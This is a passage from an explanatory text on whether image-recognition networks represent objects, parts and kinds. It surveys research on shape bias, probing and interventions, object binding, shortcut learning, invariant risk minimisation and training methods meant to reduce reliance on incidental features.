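Some of that gap may have other causes. The generator made the animals look like black-on-grey paintings, a style that is rare in ImageNet but common enough on the web, where SigLIP's training images came from. The researchers also scored SigLIP by matching pictures to animal names, and most of the other networks through ImageNet labels. But the unfamiliar style can't explain everything. Right up to the last layer of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces produced more similar internal activity than two wolves made of different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, sharing pieces no longer affected this similarity by the last layer.

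Shape bias predicted these scores poorly. Training on repainted photographs raised it a great deal but hardly improved performance on the anagrams, and the same was true of adversarial training. A network can get a high shape bias just by relying less on texture. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of CLIP starts its training with a strong texture bias, which then declines. This result calls for caution because the study measured the bias with the original mixed pictures.

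### What shape leaves out

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers use both texture and local shape but make little use of configuration. The strongest networks trained on captioned images, or on very large collections without labels, use all three. These networks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

This changes what we can conclude from the turtle. Paint alters texture, but it can also add false edges and curves, so it could mislead a network that relies on local shape just as easily as one that relies on texture. Paint can't move the flippers, so a network that gave enough weight to configuration might have resisted it, but Doshi and colleagues did not test this by attacking their best networks. Their results suggest that resisting attacks and recognising configuration are separate abilities, since adversarially trained networks are harder to fool but scored hardly any better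 on the anagrams.

Even perfect use of shape wouldn't show that a network knows what an object is. It could label a glass figurine of a polar bear "polar bear" from the outline alone, but the outline doesn't show that the figurine would shatter if dropped or that it was never alive.

Relying on texture does not show that a system lacks understanding, either. A diver can recognise brain coral from a close-up of its grooves, with no outline in view, and still know that it is a colony of animals.

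## Whether networks represent objects, parts and kinds internally

A classifier that labels the printed turtle "rifle" might still detect the shell and flippers in its earlier layers. To find out, researchers study the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes on when the network processes a picture. They can record and change any of these numbers.

### How researchers look inside a network

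A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of a picture from a network's activity. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activity values in one layer. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on pictures for which they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. If it correctly predicts whether the new pictures show a shell, the layer carries that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

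Researchers also study single units, each of which contributes one number to the list. They run thousands of photographs through the network and collect those that give the unit its highest values, or they start from noise and adjust the pixels to raise the value. The resulting images may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images.

Neither method shows that the network uses the information it carries. To find that out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the network's answer changes. In activation patching, they run the network on one picture but replace part of its activity with values recorded from another picture.

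*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that can illustrate the method. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One part, $B_1$, is 1 if the first two inputs match, and another, $B_2$, is 1 if the last two match. The output is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 therefore give 1, while 1, 0, 0, 0 give 0, because only the second pair matches. If the circuit is run on 1, 1, 0, 0 but $B_1$ is set to 0, its value in the other run, the output changes to 0, as it should if the circuit uses $B_1$ to track whether the first pair matches.

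Another circuit could compute $B_1$ and give the same output for all sixteen combinations of the four inputs, but work out that output directly from the inputs, without using $B_1$. A probe would find $B_1$ equally well in both circuits, but changing $B_1$ would alter the output only in the original.

Geiger and colleagues hold that what a part of a system represents depends on its effects as well as its causes. By that standard, the second circuit carries information about the first pair without using it as a representation. They also warn that the conclusion depends on how researchers match parts of a network with parts of a theory. If the matching rules are too loose, researchers will credit networks with too many representations.

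### Slanted surfaces

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, provide a real example of information going unused. Most have a vision component that turns the picture into lists of numbers and a language component that receives those lists with the question. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed such models two flat, polka-dotted surfaces that met at a fold, like an open book, and asked how steeply the surfaces slanted. The pictures had no shading or outline, so the only clue was how the dots changed in size and shape. Someone looking at the printed turtle also has to judge slant, as part of seeing its solid shape despite the markings on it.

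People underestimate the slant in such pictures, but their answers rise smoothly as it increases. The models mostly gave the same few angles whatever the picture showed. Out of 400 test pictures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301 and Qwen3.6 answered exactly 0° for 274. Zhang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well answers followed the true slant, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. None of 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored above 0.16. More detailed instructions didn't help the models tested with them, and neither did four worked examples.

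In three smaller models with public weights, the researchers trained a linear probe on the numbers that the vision component passes to the language component. They used 2,000 pictures for training and the same 400 for testing.

| Model | Probe's $R^2$ for slant | Probe's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.83 | 14.5° |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.89 | 10.2° |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.89 | 10.5° |

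In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe recovered almost nothing from the numbers that enter the first layer, so it wasn't just extracting the slant directly from the pixels. Its score peaked at about 0.88 a little over halfway through the vision component's 32 layers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in turning this information into an answer. Further training supports this conclusion. After 100 passes through the 2,000 pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°, although its answers still bunched at certain angles. The researchers also tested whether a single attention head, a part of the language component that passes information from one position to another, was responsible. They disabled the heads one at a time, but the answers never began to follow the slant.

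The researchers write that "the model knows the geometry but does not say it". That claims more than the probe can show, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled pictures and the untrained model had at most four. The information could be present in the model without the model having learned to use it. The researchers also could not probe closed models such as GPT-5.4, whose failures might begin in the vision component.

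The same caution would apply to the turtle. Suppose a probe could detect the shell from Inception v3's activity even though the network classified the turtle as a rifle. This would show that the activity still carried information about the shell despite the paint, but not that the network had recognised a shell, unless changing that activity also changed the network's output.

### Units for things and features for parts

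In 2005, neuroscientists recording from single cells in patients' brains reported one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and others found similar units in CLIP. One responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, to spiders and to the written word "spider".

Neither texture nor shape can explain such a unit, since the written word "spider" looks nothing like a man in a costume. It probably results from CLIP's training, which rewards matching pictures with their captions, so that photographs, drawings and signs with similar captions come to be represented similarly. But a superhero isn't a kind of spider, and the same unit contributed to the score for "barn spider" when the researchers used CLIP's activity to choose among ImageNet labels. The unit seems to respond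 to things people mention together, which don't always belong to the same kind.

The link between words and things also made CLIP easy to fool. When Goh's group stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%, whereas a person can read the label and still see an apple.

Most units are less tidy than these and respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if networks represent more features than they have units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity $h$ as a sum

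$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity and only a few of the amounts $a_i$ differ from zero for any one picture. Researchers then look at which pictures make a given $a_i$ large.

In 2025, Samuel Stevens and others used this method to find features for parts of things, such as the coloured feathers on a bird's wing, and showed that suppressing a feature could change which species a classifier predicted. In the same year, Mateusz Pach and others changed such features in CLIP to steer the text produced by a vision-language model built on it. These interventions are better evidence than a set of images that activate a unit, because they show that a model's output depends on the feature.

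Not every feature matches a part or kind that people would name. Thomas Fel and others (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2. Some of those most useful for classification were active everywhere in the picture except on the object. A network that relies on such a feature does separate the object from its surroundings, but people wouldn't call that knowing the object's parts.

### Which patches belong to the same object

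A network could have features for shells and flippers and still fail to register that a particular shell and flipper belong to one animal. Psychologists call this grouping object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it in vision transformers, the networks that divide a picture into small patches. They trained a probe to take the activity for two patches, $x$ and $y$, and estimate the probability that both lie on the same object:

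$$p = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training determines the values of $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$. The formula multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other, which lets it detect a match. Suppose each patch has a single number, 1 or −1. The product is 1 if the numbers match and −1 if they don't. Their sum is 2 or −2 if they match and 0 if they don't, so no single threshold on the sum separates matches from mismatches. In the experiment, probes that only added the two patches' numbers did markedly worse.

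Most pairs of patches in the test photographs lay on different objects, so a probe that always output "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column below gives the share of this baseline's errors that each tested probe avoided.

| Network | What it learned from | Probe's accuracy | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Photographs alone | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Labelled photographs | 84.2% | 42% |
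| CLIP ViT-L | Images with text | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden parts of photographs | 76.3% | 14% |

The low figure for MAE suggests that the grouping comes from certain kinds of training and doesn't result automatically from dividing pictures into patches.

In one test picture, Li and colleagues placed two identical red cars beside a red car of another make and a red boat. DINOv2's early layers grouped patches by surface, putting the red car with the boat's red hull. The middle layers increasingly distinguished the individual cars. The later layers grouped all the red cars together, apparently by kind rather than by individual.

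Lopes objects that networks respond to something turtle-like without representing any particular turtle. The middle layers did separate two cars that looked exactly alike. But they apparently relied on where each car was, so the result doesn't show that the network could identify the same car in another photograph.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They took the part of the activity that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained a small add-on that outlines objects and measured how much its outlines overlapped the correct ones. For individual objects, the overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they gave all the patches of each object the same correct signal, the overlap rose to 37.0%. This suggests that the grouping matters, but the shuffling may also have scrambled other information, since the researchers had to assume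 that the probe separates grouping from everything else. They say they haven't established a causal link with performance on later tasks.

The word "object" may also overstate what the probe found. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that a probe becomes steadily less likely to join two patches of the same object as the distance between them grows, until the probability levels off above zero. This happened in both DINO and CLIP networks and with three types of probe. The signal is weaker on large objects, although a turtle that fills the picture is as much a single object as a small one. It also separates two objects of the same class less reliably than two of different classes. Covering part of an object made no difference once Singal had allowed for the object's size. He concludes that the network marks which nearby regions go together.

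### Kinds, and what people find similar

Although ImageNet training treats all wrong labels alike, the classifier ResNet152 arranges its categories by kind, as Doimo found in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). He treated each photograph's activity in a layer as a point and looked for places where the points crowd together. If a point's $k$ nearest neighbours, out of $N$ points in all, fit inside a volume $V$, the local density is

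$$\rho = \frac{k}{NV}.$$

In layer 34, all the photographs formed a single cluster. By layer 97 there were two, one of animals and one of objects, and clusters for the individual labels appeared around layer 140. The arrangement of these clusters at the output still reflected the broader groups. So the untangling Buckner describes proceeds from broad groups to individual labels, in an order that resembles a classification of kinds. But animals also share fur, eyes and grassy backgrounds, and these would bring their photographs together even if the network had no concept of an animal.

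Researchers can compare how a network arranges images internally with how people judge them. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Nature, 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and others asked people to choose the odd one out of three pictures. Some trios came from three quite different categories, some from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. For a network, they paired the two pictures that produced the most similar internal activity and counted the third as its choice.

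The networks did worst on the trios from different categories, where people rely on broad distinctions such as living or non-living. They matched people's choices roughly 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This need not conflict with Doimo's finding, because a network can separate animals from objects without weighting that difference more heavily than, say, a difference in colour or background.

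Muttenthaler's group then fitted one network to a large collection of human choices, used it to predict choices for many more pictures, and trained other networks on the predictions. On broad distinctions, these networks' agreement with people rose to about 66–69%, compared with 62% between people. A network can exceed the human figure without being more human than people, because it can consistently give the most common answer. If eight people in ten choose the rifle and the other two choose the frog, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time, but a network that always chooses the rifle agrees with people 80% of the time. On fine distinctions within a category, the retrained networks still fell a few points short of people, but they became better at recognising things in unfamiliar kinds of image, which suggests that the original networks lacked something useful.

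Changde Du and others (2025), writing in Nature Machine Intelligence, reported a closer resemblance. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models, covering 1,854 objects. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The researchers then gave every object a position on 66 scales, chosen so that the positions would predict the answers. If $x_i$ lists the position of object $i$, the predicted probability of pairing $i$ with $j$ and leaving out $k$ is

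$$p = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

If the product is 3 for turtle and frog and 1 for each of the other pairs, rifle has a 79% probability of being the odd one out. Most of the scales were easy to name, such as being an animal or being food, and many resembled scales derived in the same way from human choices. The main difference was that people gave more weight to visual properties such as colour, while the models relied more on category.

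However, Du's group derived the scales from the models' answers, not by looking inside the models. ChatGPT-3.5 also produced many human-like scales without seeing any pictures. Agreement about which things are alike can therefore come from text, so it is weak evidence of whether a vision component has learned to recognise kinds by sight.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The slant study found good information inside networks that gave wrong answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse, that perfect output can come from disordered internal representations.

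Researchers have studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because there are so few inputs, the researchers could also plot each unit's value at every position as a picture.

One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and a program altered and combined the networks that drew them to make the next generation. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same layout of units, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way until it drew an apparently identical skull.

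In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts to the end, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the output layer, and many units show fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. The same kind of change in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

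Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's interior a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one regularity through several separate mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with each other. The folding arithmetic that untangled turtles from rifles shows what fracture means. A network can compute the distance of $x$ from zero in either of these ways:

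$$k\,\big[\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x).$$

With $k$, $a$ and $b$ all equal to 1, the two versions give identical outputs. Raising $k$ to 1.2 makes both sides steeper and keeps them symmetrical, while raising $a$ to 1.2 changes only one side. The first version records in one place that the sides match, and the second doesn't record it at all. Freeborn's "fractured understanding", a patchwork of local rules, is much the same idea.

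The trained network's features could be orderly but spread across several units. If one unit carries "eye plus mouth" and another carries "eye minus mouth", each looks muddled alone, but adding and subtracting them recovers both features. To test this possibility, Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still lost its structure, while the bred network's skull continued to vary in meaningful ways.

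The comparison has other weaknesses. Training a network on a single picture does little to favour representing symmetry, because the network can reproduce the picture just as well by drawing the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a more unified network, but they didn't try it. ImageNet classifiers do learn from many examples of each category. The bred network also had an advantage, because visitors kept choosing pictures whose variations they liked, which favoured networks whose pictures varied in sensible ways.

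The evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed in all three attempts with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it had separate mechanisms for adding different things. GPT-4 got both right, and they reply that wider training may have hidden this separation without removing it. That is possible, but it means correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so only examining the model's internals could refute it.

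In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the earlier paper, tested whether the disorder does any harm. They repeatedly retrained both kinds of network to change one part of a picture and then restore it. The rest of the picture was damaged much less in the bred networks. This advantage depended on choosing changes that suited the network's existing structure, such as opening the skull's mouth.

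Such disorder may be avoidable. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress as well as for doing its task. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had a visibly more regular internal structure. On a division task similar to Freeborn's remainders, the method cut the training steps a network needed to solve unseen problems to about a twelfth of the usual number. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that even ordinary training can find well-organised solutions to the picture task, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection.

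That paper leaves out convolutional networks and transformers because it is unclear what a well-organised solution would look like in them. The same difficulty makes it hard to repeat the skull experiment with a classifier. A skull is symmetrical, so anyone can see whether a network has recorded the symmetry, but nobody has a network known to represent turtles well to compare with Inception v3.

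## How a learner could tell incidental features from those that matter

A network that represented turtles well would keep its answer when someone repainted a turtle and change it when someone put a rifle in the turtle's place. To state this exactly, suppose that a picture $x$ results from the kind of thing it shows, $k$, and from everything else, $s$, such as pose, lighting, paint and background:

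$$x = g(k, s).$$

A classifier $f$ treats $s$ as incidental if, for every kind $k$ and any two settings $s$ and $s'$,

$$f(g(k, s)) = f(g(k, s')).$$

A program that called everything a turtle would meet this condition, so the classifier must also give different answers for different kinds. No classifier could meet the condition for every possible setting $s$, since a turtle can't be recognised in total darkness. Someone therefore has to choose the range of settings over which the answer should hold.

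The training procedure receives $x$ and a label for $k$, but not $s$. The network has to learn from examples which differences between pictures go with the kind and which don't.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with cows and camels. Suppose someone collects 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. A rule that uses only the background would label 95% of the photographs correctly. A rule that uses only the animal's shape would label only 90% correctly, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If the proportions were reversed, with 950 cows on sand and 950 camels on grass, the background rule's accuracy would fall to 5%, while the shape rule's would stay at 90%.

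If the shape rule makes its mistakes equally often on either background, using both clues is no more accurate than using the background alone. When the two clues disagree, the background favours its animal by 19 to 1 and the shape favours the other by 9 to 1, so the background is right about twice as often. The most accurate rule therefore follows the background every time. New photographs from the same source wouldn't expose this reliance on the background, and neither would a collection a thousand times larger with the same proportions.

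Something like this happens with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, on pictures of cows. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals set off by walking past. They trained Inception v3, the network that the printed turtle fooled, on photographs from ten places in the American Southwest. They tested it on photographs taken on other days at the same ten places and on photographs from nine new places, with much the same mix of species.

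| Input | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the errors, but the network still makes more than twice as many mistakes at the new places. The background therefore explains only part of the difference. Each camera also has its own angle and lighting, which cropping doesn't remove. Researchers still use these photographs to test whether recognition carries over to new places. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti.

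### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls a rule like "grass means cow" a shortcut. It works on the training data and on new data of the same sort, but fails when the incidental feature changes. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one laboratory found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had appeared to be telling colours apart, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

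In the example with cows, 100 of the 2,000 photographs contradict the background rule, so a learner that could recognise shapes perfectly would have some reason to prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues built a case with no exceptions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged this way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned the positions. The training pictures gave no reason to prefer any one of at least three rules that fitted them: shape, position and the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons because they were smaller.

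The network's design determined which rule it learned. A convolutional network treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, so it would not have learned the rule about position. But whoever chooses that design is assuming that position doesn't matter. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data can't replace assumptions. Each proposed remedy therefore brings in its own assumption.

### Altering the training pictures

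The most direct remedy is to tell the learner what is incidental. Before each training step, a program alters the photograph in some way $t$, chosen at random from a list $T$, and keeps the label:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),\, y)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the usual error. If $T$ contains left-right flips, the network learns to give a picture and its mirror image the same label. Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both work this way.

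The method assumes that whoever writes the list knows what is incidental and can change it without changing anything else. A flip that is harmless for a photograph of a cow turns a "b" into a "d". The list also has to include whichever change will later cause mistakes. Beery and colleagues altered their training pictures with random crops, flips and colour changes, but none of these moved an animal to a different place, and the network still made twice as many mistakes in new places.

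Someone could cut out the cows and camels and paste them onto random backgrounds. The background rule would then score 50%, and the shape rule would score higher. But cutting out a cow requires knowing where it is, which is much of what the network was supposed to learn.

### Comparing several places

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a method that can identify incidental features without anyone specifying them. They assume that the photographs come from several environments, such as different countries, and that how well an incidental feature predicts the category varies between environments.

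Suppose two countries each supply equal numbers of cows and camels. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on grass and 80% of the camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90%. An animal on grass is then a cow with a probability of 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single level of confidence is right in both. If an animal with a cow-like shape is a cow with a probability of 0.9 in both countries, a learner could use that consistency to identify shape as the feature that matters and background as incidental.

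Invariant risk minimisation turns this into a rule for training. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that turns a picture into features and $w$ the last step, which turns features into an answer. Let $R^e$ be the average error in environment $e$. The method looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

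In words, the features must allow one last step that is the best possible in every environment at once. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this problem as generally infeasible, because checking each condition requires a search of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

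Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the network's scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if making the network slightly more or less confident wouldn't lower its error in any environment. A network that used a probability of 0.85 for grass would be too confident in one country and not confident enough in the other, so both countries would add to the penalty.

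The test of the method used handwritten digits, each labelled by whether it was below five. A quarter of the labels were wrong on purpose, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Each digit was also coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set.

| Training | Accuracy, training sets | Accuracy, test set |
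|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, with the digits in grey | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method recovered most of what ordinary training had lost, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. Removing the colour worked better still, as the last row shows, but that requires knowing the problem in advance.

The method is more limited than this result suggests. It can only reject clues that vary between the training environments. If 95% of cows stood on grass in both countries, it could not reject grass as a clue. Arjovsky and colleagues proved only for linear models that what holds in the training environments will hold elsewhere, and the proof needs more environments as the representation grows. They tried and failed to extend the proof to nonlinear networks.

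The gap matters because the formula allows a flexible network to follow shape on pictures that resemble the training ones and background on all others. Elan Rosenfeld and others proved in 2020 that such failures can occur. That same year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared it with ordinary training and several other methods on seven collections of pictures, including Beery's camera-trap pictures. With careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well as any other method.

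Arjovsky and colleagues had half expected this. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two imaginary students, one of whom points out that people label photographs by looking at them. A person calls a cow a cow on any background, so the link between the whole picture and the label is already stable. Ordinary training should learn that link if it has enough varied photographs and a network able to fit them all. On this view, networks use shortcuts because some kinds of picture are missing from the training data and because the shortcut is often simpler than the right rule.

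Most collections also don't record which environment each photograph came from. Researchers usually shuffle the photographs before dividing them into training and test sets, which discards any evidence that a clue varied from place to place.

### Content and style

Another approach tries to recover the causes of a picture $x$, divided into content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. If a network could infer both from $x$, it could use only the content to choose a label. Ideally it would learn to separate them without labels, since unlabelled pictures are plentiful.

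Francesco Locatello and others proved in 2019 that this is impossible without further assumptions. A case with two causes shows why. Let $c$ be how domed a turtle's shell is and $s$ how bright the light is, and suppose that they vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$a = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new quantities $a$ and $b$ also vary independently and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine $c$ and $s$. A world in which $a$ and $b$ were the basic causes would therefore produce exactly the same pictures in the same proportions. A learner that settled on $a$ and $b$ would have mixed up the shell with the light, and no number of pictures would reveal the mistake.

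The theorem extends this to any two or more independent causes. There are always infinitely many ways to remix them so that each new quantity depends on all the old ones while the pictures stay the same. The proof stretches each cause until it follows a bell curve, rotates them together as in the example, and then undoes the stretching. Locatello and others also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to tell, without some labels, which ones had separated the causes well.

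The theorem does not rule out success for learners that have more information. In 2021 Julius von Kügelgen and others proved that a network can isolate the content if it learns from pairs of pictures that share their content and differ in style. They assume, among other things, that each picture contains enough information to recover both content and style. In practice researchers usually make such pairs by altering one photograph in two ways, so their choice of alterations determines what counts as style, as it does in ordinary training. Successive frames of a video would supply pairs without anyone choosing alterations, because a turtle stays the same while its pose changes. But the pond behind it usually stays the same too, so the network would treat it as content.

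### Starting with an infant's view

Some recent methods change what a network learns first. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of how sight improves from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training photographs. Early in training, their program blurs each photograph, removes most of its colour, and erases faint patterns by breaking the image down into waves and deleting those weaker than a threshold. All three effects fade as training continues. The method treats fine and faint detail as incidental, or at least as something a learner should do without at first.

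A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories had an accuracy of 63.0% and a shape bias of 0.34. A mild version of the schedule raised accuracy to 65.0% and shape bias to 0.70. A version with a longer "childhood" reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The most extreme version reached a shape bias of 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old child.

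When Lu and colleagues used the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network classified pictures by shape less often. Contrast had the largest effect, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. Shape bias was 0.73 with the contrast schedule alone and 0.41 with blur alone.

Scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, such as a village laid out like a cat, provide a more persuasive test than shape bias, which is a doubtful measure. The ordinary network identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, a network trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%, and the network with the most extreme schedule in 36.2%. That last network identified the scene in only 20.1% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for other networks. This is some evidence that the schedule reduces reliance on backgrounds as well as textures, even though a green field would still be recognizable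 after a good deal of blurring.

The results on adversarial examples are harder to interpret. Accuracy under one standard attack rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack could change each pixel value by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and far less than the changes to the printed turtle's colouring.

### Line drawings first

Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, removed surfaces altogether by using a program to turn the photographs in STL-10, a collection with ten categories, into line drawings. They trained a small network on the drawings and then on the original photographs. This network classified 73.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a network trained only on photographs. On pictures that mix two categories, it also gave the category that matched the shape more often.

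On ImageNet, with a different network, the gain was much smaller, from 67.9% to 68.8%. This network trained on the drawings for 32 passes before its 64 passes through the photographs, so part of that gain could come from longer training, unless the comparison network also trained for 96 passes.

Training first on pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso also helped on STL-10, though less than line drawings did, so some of the benefit comes from seeing the same objects in any second form. A network recognised 62.6% of new drawings straight after training on drawings, but only 29.5% after it was then trained on photographs. That is still better than the 16.7% recognised by a network that had never seen a drawing, but the drop suggests that training on photographs made the network rely more on surfaces again.

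The assumption here is built into the program that makes the drawings, because it selects which lines to keep. It was trained to preserve depth and whatever CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, detects in the photograph. So what CLIP learned from captions has already helped determine what is incidental before the new network is given its first drawing.

### Help from language

ImageNet's labels treat a terrapin and a rifle as equally wrong answers for a box turtle. A language model trained on text has information about which of them is closer. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of using this information. One uses written descriptions of the labels. For a batch of $N$ pictures, $S_v$ lists how similar the network's features are for each pair of pictures, and $S_l$ lists how similar the descriptions of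 their labels are. Training adds a penalty for any difference between the lists:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2.$$

The other method places part of a trained language model, with its weights fixed, between the image network and the final scores, and it uses no descriptions.

One of their tests closely resembles the example with cows and camels. It uses images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, so that in training most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land.

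| Test pictures | Ordinary training | With descriptions | With part of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Both methods help, but guessing at random between the two possible answers would be right half the time. Even with help from language, the network still mislabels four out of five waterbirds on land.

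The gains were larger when the network had to label photographs of faces as male or female, with hair colour as the shortcut. Descriptions raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. But accuracy still rose to 68.9% when Gowda and colleagues gave the labels the wrong descriptions, and to 67.3% when they used a language model with random weights. So most of the gain didn't depend on what the descriptions meant.

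The formula suggests why, since with two labels the language model supplies only one number, the similarity between the two descriptions. That number is the target similarity for any two pictures with different labels, and the target for two pictures with the same label is always 1. Swapping the descriptions wouldn't change the number, and a network can't learn from it that hair colour is incidental or that waterbirds sometimes walk on land. The descriptions' meaning can matter more when there are more labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, wrong descriptions lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.1%, while the right ones raised it to 95.1%.

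### Incidental to what

The symbol $s$ stands for everything that doesn't determine the kind. Buckner points out that what this includes depends on the task. Colour is incidental to whether something is a chair, but nearly essential for sorting tomatoes by ripeness. In a photo of a cow on a beach, the sand is background for the label "cow" but not for the label "beach". Geirhos and colleagues say the intended rule in their stars and moons example is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

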